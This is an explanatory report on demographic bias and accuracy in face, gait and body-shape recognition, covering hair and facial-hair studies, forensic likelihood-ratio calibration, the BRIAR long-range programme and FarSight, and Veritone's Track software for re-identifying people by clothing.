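Albiero and colleagues took one image of each person and merged the most similar embeddings step by step into clusters. Women's embeddings merged at smaller distances than men's, except where the two sexes had similar false match rates. The researchers suggested that women's faces vary less in size and shape, but did not test this.

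A year later, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, attributed the gap to differences among men instead. A bearded man and a clean-shaven man look less alike than two clean-shaven men, and the same goes for a bald man and one with hair. Women mostly don't differ from each other in these ways, so similarity scores between strangers are lower for men. In the MORPH portraits, software detected facial hair in 70% of images of white men and 90% of images of African American men.

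To remove this advantage, Bhatta and colleagues dropped all images showing baldness or facial hair. They then paired each remaining image of a woman with the image of a man whose hair covered the most similar area, and kept the pair only if the overlap was above 0.8. They measured the gap with d-prime, the distance between men's and women's average scores relative to the spread of the scores. A d-prime of 0 means no gap.

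| Gap between men and women (d-prime) | Different people, before | Different people, after | Same person, before | Same person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American, ArcFace | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| African American, balanced training | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| White, ArcFace | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| White, balanced training | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.028 |

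With both algorithms, the gap in different-person scores shrank by about three-quarters among African Americans. Among white people, it shrank by 24% with ArcFace and by 61% with the algorithm trained on balanced data.

Balancing hair left very small samples, with 2,127 images of each sex for African Americans and 684 for white people. Bhatta and colleagues warn that some of their results may be unreliable because few pairs of images of the same person remained. To check for chance effects, they drew 1,000 random samples of the same size without balancing hair. For African Americans with ArcFace, the different-person gap averaged 0.503 in these samples, compared with 0.129 when hair was balanced. For white people, the two figures were much closer, at 0.235 and 0.185. The beard explanation therefore has strong support for African Americans and weaker support for white people.

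Bhatta and colleagues describe the 75% fall in d-prime as a 75% fall in the false match rate gap. But d-prime compares whole distributions of scores, while false matches come only from the few highest-scoring pairs of strangers, so the false match rate gap could have shrunk by more or less than 75%.

Two strangers seem to score higher when the same parts of their faces are hidden in the same way. Two bald strangers scored higher on average than two strangers with hair, and a bald man paired with a man with hair scored lowest. In NIST's test, a mask on one face slightly reduced false matches, and masks on both greatly increased them. A group whose members often wear similar coverings could therefore have more false matches among its members, but neither study tested a covering worn mainly by one group.

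### FHIBE: consented photographs with labels for pose and visibility

Hair also mattered in a much more varied set of pictures, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). Sony's AI division built it, and Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature*. FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Unlike the people in PIPA, everyone identifiable in FHIBE agreed to this use. Sony required its suppliers to pay them at least the local minimum wage, and they can withdraw their pictures at any time without returning the money.

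Participants reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry, skin tone and hairstyle, and chose from 16 body poses. Annotators added two classes of head pose and marked 33 points on the face and body, such as the inner corner of the right eye. The number of visible points shows how much of a person is hidden. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a difference between groups is due to pose or visibility.

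Xiang and colleagues tested three face verification models, including ArcFace. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of different-person pairs were wrongly matched, then measured the share of same-person pairs that the models accepted. All three models were less accurate for people who use "she/her", and the researchers traced this to that group's more varied hairstyles.

This supports the earlier hair studies but is weaker evidence of a cause, because Xiang and colleagues looked for labels that often occurred with errors and did not equalise the hair and measure again. They also appear to have set a separate threshold for each group. If so, a group in which strangers look more alike gets a stricter threshold and loses more correct matches, so the result mixes false matches with missed ones.

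Hair had a different effect on face detection, the step before recognition. The detector RetinaFace did worse on people who use "he/him", partly because of baldness. Women without visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear, which left the outline of the face clear and made detection easier. A covering can therefore help detection even if it makes recognition harder.

FHIBE's most direct evidence on hidden bodies comes from person detection, in which software only has to find people in a picture. Accuracy was higher for people with darker skin, whereas an older dataset, FACET, had shown the opposite. One detector's accuracy depended on how many of a person's marked points were visible. When many were visible, Xiang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference by skin tone, and they concluded that most of the disparity came from partly hidden people. This is what we would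 expect if hiding part of a person widens the gap. However, a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller set of images, and finding a person is a different task from identifying one.

FHIBE can't settle the question for someone like Carla, because every image had to show the head with at least three identifiable points on the face. Most people in it are close to the camera, near the centre of the image and largely visible. It also has a median of only nine images for each combination of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone.

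### Poor images and the strength of evidence

A blurred or tiny image hides facial detail without covering the face. In court, the question is how strongly a resemblance in such an image supports the claim that it shows the suspect. Forensic experts increasingly express this as a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = probability of this score if the images show the same person ÷ probability of this score if they show different people

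An LR of 1,000 means the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person than if they show different people. It does not mean the odds of guilt, or even of identity, are 1,000 to 1. To get the odds that the images show the same person, a court would have to multiply the LR by the odds based on the other evidence.

In calibration, a laboratory uses pairs of images whose identities it knows to learn how to convert scores into likelihood ratios (LRs). If scores differ between groups, a single calibration will be wrong for some of them. In an invented example, the calibration data contain equal numbers of pairs from groups A and B. A certain score occurs in 20% of same-person pairs in both groups, but it is four times as common among pairs of strangers in group B as in group A.

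| | Same person | Different people | Correct LR | LR from shared calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 0.10% | 200 | 80 |
| Group B | 20% | 0.40% | 50 | 80 |
| Both together | 20% | 0.25% | – | 80 |

Suppose the other evidence leaves 100 equally likely people, including the suspect. The shared LR of 80 gives a 45% probability that the suspect is the person in the image. The correct probability is 34% if the suspect is from group B and 67% if the suspect is from group A. The shared calibration therefore overstates the evidence against suspects from group B and understates it against those from group A.

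Geradts (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups because few real collections contain surveillance images of enough people with known identities. Eight recognisers, including a commercial one used in forensic work, compared passport photos with other portraits, everyday scenes, simulated video, and CCTV stills in which the face was about 64 or 32 pixels wide. The threshold for each type of image allowed a false match rate of 0.1% across all groups.

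On passport photos, the groups hardly differed. On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian, Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false match rate, while European faces had almost no false matches. Averaged over seven systems, using one calibration for all groups roughly doubled the likelihood ratio for Indonesian faces relative to the average group, and reduced it to about 40% for Northern European faces. These two groups were the extremes, and their ratios differed by a factor of more than five.

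Geradts advises against calibrating each group separately to reduce the differences between groups, because the laboratory would have to establish the suspect's group and bring it into the evidence, and because separate calibration did not improve the likelihood ratios overall. Taking image quality into account made the likelihood ratios more accurate on video but left the differences between groups unchanged. The newest recogniser was the most accurate on CCTV stills but had the largest group differences on video.

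Another remedy also compares each probe image with 600 other faces and measures how far the suspect's score stands out from theirs. A high score then counts for less if a blurred face resembles everybody. A version that used only the 100 most similar faces halved the LR differences on artificial video. But on real surveillance images of 130 people, it gave 4–7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1, which wrongly supports the conclusion that they are the same person. The version with all 600 faces worked well on the real images but reduced the group differences less.

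Artificial faces also introduce their own bias. One image generator made West African faces so similar that Geradts had to discard 70% of them as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of Northern European ones. Switching to a second generator roughly halved the measured differences in LRs. Geradts therefore repeated the test on two collections of real web photographs, BFW and RFW. The table shows how a shared calibration changed the LR, relative to the average group. A value of 2 means the evidence appeared twice as strong as it should.

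| Group | BFW (800 people) | RFW (about 4,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Asian | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Black | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The shared calibration understated the evidence for white faces and overstated it for Indian faces in both collections. The size of the effect differed greatly between the collections, and for Asian faces the direction differed too. Artificial faces can therefore help researchers detect a likely bias and compare remedies, but a court can't use them to work out how much to correct a likelihood ratio in a particular case.

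The results on real faces also make it less certain that poor image quality widens the gap. In FairFace, another collection of real faces, the highest false match rate for any group was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest on the original photographs. After Geradts degraded them to CCTV quality, the ratio was only slightly higher, at 3.2 to 3.9. Degrading the pictures in BFW, which are already small, changed little. NIST also found large differences between groups on good application portraits. The near-absence of differences on the artificial passport photos may therefore not carry over to real photos.

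A system's default setting can also hide differences between groups. With its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22% of the images, mostly those with small faces from CCTV and video. A laboratory that tested only the rest would have excluded many of the images where the groups differ most.

### Which combinations researchers have measured

| What is hidden or degraded | Overall effect on errors | Comparison between groups |
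|---|---|---|
| Lower face, by a mask | Measured for 152 algorithms | None in NIST's 2020 test |
| Half the face, in a 90-degree side view | Measured by NIST | None in the figures above |
| Sides of the face, by hair | Measured on nearly frontal portraits | Men and women, separately for white, African American and Asian people |
| Parts of the body | Measured for finding people | Skin tone, but not for identifying people |
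| Facial detail, by blur and low resolution | Measured on artificial and real faces | Ancestry, sex and age, mainly for false matches |
| The whole face, seen from behind | Not measured in these tests | None |

The evidence clearly indicates that hair widens the gap between women and men. It covers more of women's faces, and most of the gap in false non-matches disappears when the visible area is equal. The groups also clearly differ when images are blurred, but the real photographs are only weak evidence that poor quality makes the difference much larger.

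Some of the most common combinations in practice are untested. None of these studies reports how often systems fail to recognise women with long hair from the side, dark-skinned people in real masks, or women in headscarves. They also don't test several obstacles together, such as a mask on a turned head in a blurred picture. Multiplying the separate effects to estimate the combined one would be a guess, because a mask adds little if hair or the angle already hides the same part of the face.

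## The BRIAR programme: recognising the whole body from far away

In the tests described so far, the camera was usually close enough to capture a face in some detail, even when hair, a mask or the angle hid part of it. From several hundred metres away, or from a drone, the whole face may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR) is a US research programme on identifying people in such footage. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), runs the programme. ODNI announced it in March 2022 in *IARPA Launches New Biometric Technology Research Program* (2022).

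According to IARPA's programme summary, *BRIAR* (2025), the programme aims to develop software that can recognise people from 300 metres or more, through air turbulence, and from watchtowers or drones that look down at 20 degrees or more. The software must find and follow people in video, then identify them by face, gait and body shape. IARPA planned 48 months for the programme. AFCEA, a US defence and intelligence association, lists the intended uses as counterterrorism, border security, and the protection of troops, infrastructure and transport.

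At these distances, moving air bends the light unevenly, which makes the image ripple and blur. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* that a view from above is unlike most training images and that parts of the body hide one another. Cameras also shake, and *Whole-body Detection, Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (2023) notes that the shaking in BRIAR's videos gets much worse with range.

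### The data and the tests

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) lists training data for 3,194 people, in about 211,000 videos and 665,000 still images. The US government and five research teams recorded these people from up to 1,000 metres away and at angles of up to 50 degrees.

The reference database contains sharp indoor pictures and videos taken from several angles, while the probes are outdoor videos. *You Can Run but not Hide* (2023), a study of gait recognition, reports that people wear different clothes in the two sets. BRIAR therefore resembles the Day split of the photo album tests, in which familiar clothes did not help identify people.

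The test set has 424 people. Each of two reference databases holds about half of them, plus about 670 distractors, who never appear in a probe video. The test people missing from a database can serve as strangers whom the system should reject when searching it.

The testers sort the probe videos by camera position and by whether the face is usable. "Control" videos are filmed from ground level at less than 75 metres, and "treatment" videos from long range or from above. In "face included" videos of either type, the face is visible and the head is at least 20 pixels high. In "face restricted" videos, the face is hidden, too small or otherwise unusable.

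### From a video to three embeddings

FarSight, the system that Liu and colleagues built for BRIAR, processes a video as follows:

1. It detects bodies and faces. A second detector has to confirm each body, because the first sometimes took traffic cones for people.
2. It follows each person from frame to frame. It also stores what their body looks like, so that it does not swap two people when one walks in front of the other.
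3. It tries to undo the effect of turbulence on the face. Restoration can invent features that belong to nobody, so a separate classifier skips this step when it is unlikely to help.
4. It computes one embedding each for face, gait and body shape, and combines their similarity scores.

Restoration helped only a little in a test on faces, raising the share of same-person pairs that FarSight accepted from 62.9% to 64.1% at a false match rate of 0.1%.

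Ordinary face recognisers depend on accurate alignment, which is difficult when the face is blurred. FarSight's network also takes the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth as input, so it can still relate the parts of the face to one another if the face is crooked in the frame. Its face embedding has 512 numbers.

FarSight uses a method called BigGait to recognise people by their gait. Older methods first reduce each frame to a silhouette or a stick figure, whereas BigGait processes the output of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, in three branches. The first masks the background, the second extracts the form of the body, and the third smooths away fine texture, such as the pattern of a shirt, to leave something close to a skeleton. A final network turns the sequence of frames into an embedding of 8,192 numbers. Because the second branch keeps the form of the body, a "gait" match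 may depend partly on build.

The body-shape embedding has 2,048 numbers. CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, described the people in the training images using 16 pairs of opposites, such as "muscular" and "slender" or "long torso" and "short torso". The embedding network learned to match its output for each body to these descriptions. Training on artificial three-dimensional bodies also made the network rely more on shape and less on clothes.

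### Combining the scores when a cue is weak or missing

Averaging the three scores would give a useless face as much influence as a clear one. FarSight therefore estimates the quality of the face as a weight W between 0 and 1. Several small networks, called experts, each combine the scores in their own way. W controls an expert that favours the face, and 1 − W controls one that favours the other cues:

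combined score = W × score from the face expert + (1 − W) × score from the other expert

In this invented and simplified example, one expert uses only the face and the other uses only gait and body shape. The probe video shows Carla from far away, and her face is so blurred that it looks more like Dina's.

| Candidate | Face | Gait and body shape | Combined, W = 0.9 | Combined, W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
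| Carla | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dina | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

If the system wrongly rates the face as good, it picks Dina. If it gives the face a low weight, it picks Carla. A weight of 0 would leave the decision entirely to gait and body shape, as is necessary when Carla's back is turned. *FusionAgent* (2026) also selects which recognition models to use for each video.

*TransFIRA+* (Tu, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that counts a missing cue as zero. In PIPER, a zero would have counted against particular people, because the gaps differed from one candidate to the next. Here, if the probe has no face, every candidate loses the face score, so the zero does not change their ranking. It does lower their totals, so a fixed threshold is stricter for anyone whose face is hidden, unless the system rescales the total. Suppose the threshold is 1.2, and Carla's true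 match scores 0.8 for the face and 0.7 for the body. She passes with 1.5 when she faces the camera but fails with 0.7 when she turns away.

### FarSight's results for each cue

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for the treatment videos, which were filmed from long range or from above. The first figure in each cell is for videos with a visible face, and the second is for videos without a usable one.

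| Cue | Same-person pairs accepted, at a false match rate of 0.1% | Right person among the first 20 candidates | Right person returned, at a false positive identification rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4% / 30.7% | 80.0% / 42.9% | 42.9% / 17.5% |
| Gait | 66.3% / 61.2% | 93.2% / 90.6% | 24.1% / 21.7% |
| Body shape | 55.4% / 47.8% | 82.9% / 79.1% | 16.9% / 13.4% |
| All three | 83.1% / 65.0% | 95.5% / 91.0% | 55.1% / 30.7% |

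Face recognition accuracy falls by roughly half when the face is unusable, while accuracy from gait and body shape falls by only a few points. Face recognition still performs well above chance in those videos, so some of the "unusable" faces evidently contain identifying information.

Gait recognition looks excellent in the middle column but poor in the last one. The middle column counts a search as successful if the right person is among the 20 closest matches out of nearly 900. The last column also requires the system to reject 99% of strangers, and many strangers walk and look so much like somebody in the database that the threshold for a match has to be raised. Gait therefore seems better suited to narrowing down a list of candidates than to identifying a person.

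When the face is unusable, the combined system, too, misses about seven in ten of the people it should find. At the same setting, it would wrongly flag about one in 100 passers-by who are not in the database.

Quality weighting helped most when the face was visible. On an earlier version of the test, a plain combination of scores accepted 77.8% of same-person pairs with visible faces, and quality weighting raised this to 81.0%. For unusable faces, it raised the share only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

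Liu and colleagues also cite NIST's test of faces in video, which used BRIAR data with one frontal photograph per person as the reference. FarSight missed 32% of the people in the database at a false positive identification rate of 1%. Another BRIAR team's system missed 54%, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. FarSight's lead in this test applies only to face recognition.

Distance is a poor guide to how hard it is to recognise someone. The first version of the system, described in *FarSight* (2023), used the face to rank the right person among the top 20 candidates in 66% of searches at 100 metres and 91% at 400 metres. Its developers attributed the difference to the cameras, which at longer range were more like those in the training data.

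The lens also matters a great deal. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) used a zoom lens to photograph volunteers who stood still and faced the camera from 100 metres away. With three reference pictures per person and thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%, four face recognisers failed to match the volunteers only 0.7% to 2.1% of the time. Without zoom, the faces shrank to about 18 by 22 pixels. In pictures taken without zoom from a third-floor camera, the recognisers' rates of false matches and missed matches were both 37% to 44%, compared with 50% for guessing.

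### Choosing which frames to trust

A surveillance video can have hundreds of frames of one person, most of them bad. A system usually averages the frames' embeddings into one, called a template, which a few useless frames can spoil. Sharpness is not a reliable guide to good frames, because a network can recognise some blurred faces and fail to recognise some clear ones.

TransFIRA, the method that Tu and colleagues extend in TransFIRA+, asks how well a particular network can recognise each frame. During training, the researchers know who is in every picture and can compute two numbers:

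- own similarity: how close the frame's embedding is to the average embedding of the right person
- margin: own similarity minus the similarity to the nearest wrong person

If a frame of Carla has a similarity of 0.60 to her own average and 0.40 to Dina's, the margin is +0.20. If the figures are 0.45 and 0.50, the margin is −0.05, and the network would take her for Dina. A second network learns to predict both numbers from the picture alone, so it can also judge frames of unknown people. The system then drops every frame with a predicted margin of zero or less and averages the rest, weighting each by its predicted own similarity:

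template = Σ w_k z_k / Σ w_k

Here z_k is the embedding of frame k and w_k its weight.

On a BRIAR face test with a false match rate of one in a million, this raised the share of accepted same-person pairs from 8.5% to 59.8%. The 8.5% starting point was unusually low and came from a network trained on ordinary web photographs. Another network, trained on BRIAR itself, accepted 75.0% with plain averaging. Training on the right kind of footage therefore helped more than careful frame selection, but a user who cannot retrain the recogniser may only be able to select frames.

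Bodies needed an extra step. The body network's similarities were nearly all close to 1 for right and wrong people alike, with a mean of 0.97, so the weights hardly differed. Tu and colleagues spread the similarities out with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1. For example, three frames scoring 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 would each get about a third of the weight. If the curve turns these scores into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the shares become 60%, 33% and 7%. With this correction, combined face and body identification improved on two multi-camera datasets that were not used to train the predictor.

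Frame selection could also introduce a demographic differential. If the predictor rates frames of dark-skinned people in poor light as unrecognisable, the system will drop more of their frames. If it drops every frame of a person, it makes no template for them. As with Apple's filter, a test using only the remaining frames would not detect this.

### Re-identification and its dependence on clothes

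BRIAR systems search for people in a database of known identities, whereas person re-identification only links sightings of the same person on different cameras. The methods overlap, since both compare embeddings of the whole body. But a re-identification network learns to rely heavily on clothing, such as a red coat, because people rarely change clothes in the few minutes between sightings.

In 2020, Dietlmeier and colleagues tested how much such networks rely on the face. They blurred the faces in several standard re-identification datasets and ran a range of existing systems on them. Accuracy hardly fell, and training on the blurred pictures made up the small loss. This fits with the datasets, in which faces are small and people mostly wear the same clothes at every camera. Blurring faces therefore does little to stop this kind of tracking. The result does not show that a system could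 find the same people a week later, in different clothes.

*AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three re-identification networks on BRIAR videos. The best, SemReID, ranked the right person first in 34.8% of searches and among the first ten in 66.3%. Distance and turbulence lower these figures, as well as clothes.

*MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) presents a gait dataset that removes those other causes. It includes 199 people filmed walking in a laboratory, 64 of whom came back on another day, up to about four months later. When training and test recordings came from the same session, the best systems were right almost every time. When they came from different sessions, no system reached 80% accuracy. With an ordinary video camera, the best system fell from about 100% to between 59% and 73%, depending on the camera position. These systems were given only silhouettes,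 without colour or pattern, but a thicker coat or different shoes still change the outline, and people may also walk differently from day to day.

The results were much worse outdoors. Komaty and colleagues recorded 70 people from up to 100 metres away in two sessions several weeks apart. The best gait system for each of two camera set-ups ranked the right person first in 27% and 29% of searches. Both figures fell to 24% when people changed their jackets. BiggerGait, a successor to the method in FarSight, scored 9% and 3% without a change of jacket, compared with about 1.4% for guessing. Komaty and colleagues attribute this to the difference between their footage and BiggerGait's training data. FarSight's gait results come from a network trained on BRIAR videos, so they may not carry over to other cameras either.

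### What body embeddings contain: the AttriBE study

A body embedding is meant to represent identity, which is related to build and sex. Pal and colleagues measured how much information the embeddings of three re-identification networks contain about sex, body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared), yaw (how far the body is turned to the side) and pitch (how far it is tilted relative to the camera, as in a view from above). They used about 705,000 frames of 2,077 people from BRIAR, 887 men and 1,190 women.

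Their measure is mutual information, which states how much knowing the embedding F reduces uncertainty about a trait A. It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

I(F; A) = D_KL( P(F, A) ‖ P(F) P(A) )

D_KL is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If the embedding contains nothing about the trait, the result is 0.

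Nobody can calculate this directly for embeddings of more than a thousand numbers, so Pal and colleagues trained a small network T to estimate it. T receives an embedding together with a BMI value. In the real pairs, the value belongs to the person in the picture, and in the shuffled pairs it comes from the data at random. T learns to give real pairs high scores and shuffled pairs low ones, and the estimate is

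average of T over real pairs − log( average of e^T over shuffled pairs )

If the embedding contains no information about BMI, T cannot distinguish the pairs and the estimate stays near 0. Pal and colleagues repeated each measurement five times and averaged the results.

The final layer of all three networks held the most information about BMI, followed by pitch, sex and yaw. In one network, PFD, the value for BMI rose from about 0.6 in the early layers to more than 1.2 in the last. Yaw reached about 0.75 halfway through and then fell to 0.4, as if the network first computed the direction the person was facing and then discarded most of that information. SemReID, the most accurate of the three, kept the least information about these traits, with about 0.13 for sex.

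Sex could never have overtaken BMI in PFD, however completely the network encoded it. Sex has only two values in these data, so its mutual information cannot exceed about 0.69 with natural logarithms, while BMI has many values and no such limit. Pal and colleagues warn that the values depend on how a trait is distributed and that traits should be compared with caution.

They also write that a strong BMI signal is not automatically an undesirable bias, which is reasonable. Each person has one recorded sex and roughly one BMI, so a network that identified all 2,077 people perfectly would also contain full information about both traits. Pitch is more concerning because the camera angle gives no information about who a person is. If pitch information remains in the embedding, two strangers filmed from the same steep angle may look more alike to the network than they should.

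A system that encodes build can still make more errors for some builds than for others. In an invented example, a database holds 100 people, of whom 60 have an average build and 5 are very heavy. The system confuses one in 1,000 pairs of strangers with the same build and never confuses people of different builds. A search for an average-built stranger then returns a false match in about 6% of cases, and a search for a very heavy stranger in 0.5%. If the database held mostly heavy people, heavy strangers would be wrongly matched more often instead. The same strength of encoding can therefore harm either group or neither, and finding out which requires counting the errors. People whose weight changes a lot, such as through pregnancy or illness, might also have more missed matches.

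### Errors by group and the people in the datasets

None of the studies of FarSight, AttriBE, MultiGait and GaitFace reports identification errors separately by sex, age, BMI or skin tone. They therefore leave open whether errors in recognition by gait and body shape differ between demographic groups, and which groups any difference would disadvantage. It would be a mistake to assume that the known pattern from faces applies here. Skin tone might matter less for a silhouette, provided that the software can separate a dark-skinned person from a dark background, while age, disability, loose clothing and high heels might matter more.

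The make-up of the datasets limits what researchers can learn from them. MultiGait's participants were aged 18 to 34, and 73.4% were German. All could walk unaided, and Todt and colleagues asked them to avoid loose clothes and heels. These restrictions keep the recordings clean but leave out many of the people for whom gait recognition is most likely to fail. About ten participants described their skin as dark or very dark. If they returned at the same rate as everyone else, the comparison between sessions included about three of them, so one person's result would change the group's error rate by about 33 percentage points.

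MultiGait does show that silhouettes reveal a person's sex. Todt and colleagues trained a gait network to predict it, and the network was right for 92% to 98% of people on ordinary video. As with the sex cue in photo albums, gait systems could therefore mostly confuse men with other men and women with other women.

In GaitFace, 45.7% of the 70 volunteers were women, but most had lighter skin, which Komaty and colleagues attribute to the local population. They recorded skin colour so that others can test for fairness. With so few darker-skinned participants, such a test could detect only very large differences.

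BRIAR would be the best dataset for studying bias because it has far more people. Its 2,077 labelled identities should be enough to compare men with women, or heavy people with slim ones. But access is highly restricted, as Komaty and colleagues point out, so most outside researchers cannot make these comparisons. Pal and colleagues, who had access, measured what the networks encode about sex and BMI but did not break down identification errors by either, and their BRIAR analysis did not cover skin tone.

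### People use the body too

A person usually reviews a possible match before anyone acts on it, and human reviewers also rely on more than the face. Rice, O'Toole and colleagues showed this in 2013, using face recognition software to select pictures in which the faces gave almost no useful information about identity. Viewers did little better than chance when they saw only the faces, but they were accurate when they saw the whole person, and just as accurate when the researchers removed the face and left the body.

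Yet the viewers believed they had relied mainly on facial features. Their eye movements showed that they looked less at the face and more at the body when the face was of little use, but they did not notice the change.

Recognising people by their whole body from far away is useful, but it weakens human review as a safeguard. Suppose a system like FarSight matches a distant figure to a man in the database mainly by his build. A reviewer compares the two pictures and sincerely reports that the faces look alike, when the similar build actually persuaded them. The reviewer has then relied on the same evidence as the system. To get an independent check, the operator could crop the pictures so that the reviewer compares only the faces. If the face is too blurred to compare, the reviewer can't confirm the match by face.

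## Veritone Track: following people by body and clothing where face recognition is restricted

Police in the United States can buy software that follows people without using their faces. Track, made by the Californian company Veritone, searches recorded video for a person by body size, sex, hair, clothing and accessories, and links sightings of that person from different cameras. It is a commercial form of person re-identification and does not supply a name.

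Much of what the public knows about Track comes from MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), for which Veritone demonstrated the software. The Marshall Project (2025) and Marketplace (2025) covered Track a few weeks later, but both cited that article, so their coverage isn't independent confirmation.

### The product, its users and its origin

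In the demonstration, Track analysed footage of scenes ranging from subway stations to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. The user specifies what a person looks like, and the software assembles a timeline of that person's movements across places and videos. Agencies can add footage from police body cameras, drones and public YouTube videos, as well as doorbell and phone recordings that people send at the request of police.

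MIT Technology Review reported 400 customers, including universities and police departments. Federal prosecutors began using Track for criminal investigations in August 2024. The Departments of Homeland Security and Defense use Veritone's wider range of AI tools, which includes ordinary face recognition, but the company did not say which federal agencies had Track. Public bodies accounted for only 6% of Veritone's business, though the company called them its fastest-growing market.

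The technology behind Veritone Track came from the British firm Vision Semantics. According to Queen Mary University of London, Sean Gong, its professor of visual computation, founded the firm as a spin-off in 2007. Veritone bought the firm's video recognition technology in the third quarter of 2022 and built it into a product then called Tracker.

In October 2024, Veritone announced that Track could also follow vehicles (Biometric Update, *Veritone Track updated to include AI-assisted vehicle tracking at scale*). Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, told StateScoop (2024) that police wanted to follow cars without relying on number plates, which criminals often remove or swap.

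In May 2025 Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said the company was less than a year from running Track on live video. That year has now passed. In its sales material for Track, Intel promises support for "high-volume, multi-stream video workloads", which could mean live cameras or just many recordings at once. With a live version, officers could stop a person based on a match before anyone had checked it carefully.

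### How a search by appearance works

Veritone calls each person the software finds a "human-like object". eeNews Europe describes how the software stores these as detections and returns potential matches from among them. The company's public descriptions fit the following sequence:

1. A detector finds the people in the frames of every video and cuts out a picture of each.
2. A neural network describes each cut-out, either with labels such as "red coat" or with an embedding of the whole person, like those in BRIAR.
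3. The investigator enters labels or selects one sighting of the person.
4. The software scores the stored detections against that request and ranks them.
5. The investigator confirms or rejects the candidates, and the software arranges the confirmed sightings by time and place.

Labels and embeddings fail in different ways. In an invented example, an investigator is looking for Carla, who has long dark hair, a red coat and a backpack. The software gives each label a probability and multiplies the probabilities to get a score.

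| Sighting | Woman | Long dark hair | Red coat | Backpack | Score, all four labels | Score, coat and backpack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, facing the camera | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Carla from behind, hood up | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Another woman in a red coat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

When the investigator searches with all four labels, a stranger ranks above Carla with her hood up. Dropping the two labels that depend on her head corrects the ranking here, but the investigator has to know which labels to drop. If the software treats labels as strict filters, a single wrong label removes the sighting from the results.

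An embedding needs no labels. In a company podcast, Veritone demonstrated a search that started from a single appearance of a person in a subway station and compared the person's whole visual appearance with other footage. Such a search could find Carla from behind by her coat, backpack and build together, but the investigator can't see which of these produced the match, whereas labels would show that the search was for a red coat.

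A search returns more strangers when the suspect looks ordinary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the footage contains 10,000 appearances of other people. If the suspect wears a yellow raincoat and one in 10,000 of those appearances is similar enough to match, the search returns about one wrong sighting. If the suspect wears a black jacket and jeans and one in 200 matches, it returns about 50 wrong sightings, perhaps alongside six correct ones. An investigator can reject some of these because nobody can cross a city in a minute. The rest are people who were nearby and dressed like the suspect, and carelessly confirming one of them puts a stranger into the timeline.

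Those strangers may never have had any contact with the police. Track searches everyone who walked past a camera, whereas a face search of arrest photographs can only return people in that database.

### Searching with a typed description

Newer systems let the user type what to look for. They use a model like CLIP, which turns text and pictures into embeddings in the same space, so the phrase "man with a green umbrella" is close to pictures of one. The software ranks the footage by similarity to the phrase. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes building this kind of search for Veritone's media library, but that is a separate product that broadcasters and other media companies use, so Track may not have it.

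Other systems write the descriptions in advance. *AI-enriched object insights*, a guide from the security camera maker Axis, gives an example in which the camera first reports a person, the colour of their upper clothing and whether they are carrying a bag. A general AI model then receives the picture with an instruction to list hair type, accessories, clothing and estimated age. The sample answer describes a person aged 20 to 30 with short, light brown or blonde hair, glasses, a black shoulder bag and white sneakers. It also includes "gender: Female", which the instruction did not request. This is only a sample in a manual, but it shows how a sensitive label can enter a police archive without anyone deciding to collect it.

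A typed search is more flexible than a menu and harder to restrict. A developer can leave skin colour off a menu, but an officer can type it into a text box, and can try other words if the developer blocks the obvious ones. Vague queries are also a problem because a ranking always puts somebody first, even for a query such as "suspicious man" that describes nothing visible. The order then reflects associations the model learned from captions in its training data, and those may well be linked to ethnicity or poverty.

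### Does leaving out skin colour prevent bias?

Track does not offer search by skin colour, so an officer can't ask it for every dark-skinned man who passed a station. But a Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm uses skin tone, among other attributes, to tell people apart. If the officer starts from a picture of a dark-skinned man, the candidates will therefore tend to be dark-skinned too. The strength of this tendency depends on how much weight the algorithm gives to skin tone, and Veritone gave no figure for that.

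Removing skin tone from the algorithm might not make it fairer. Skin tone helps to distinguish people who are dressed alike, so the software would probably make more false matches overall without it. But using skin tone also means that a larger share of the false matches fall on people who share the suspect's skin tone, just as using sex as a cue in photo albums concentrates errors on people of the same sex. If most suspects belong to one group, most of the people wrongly matched will also belong to that group.

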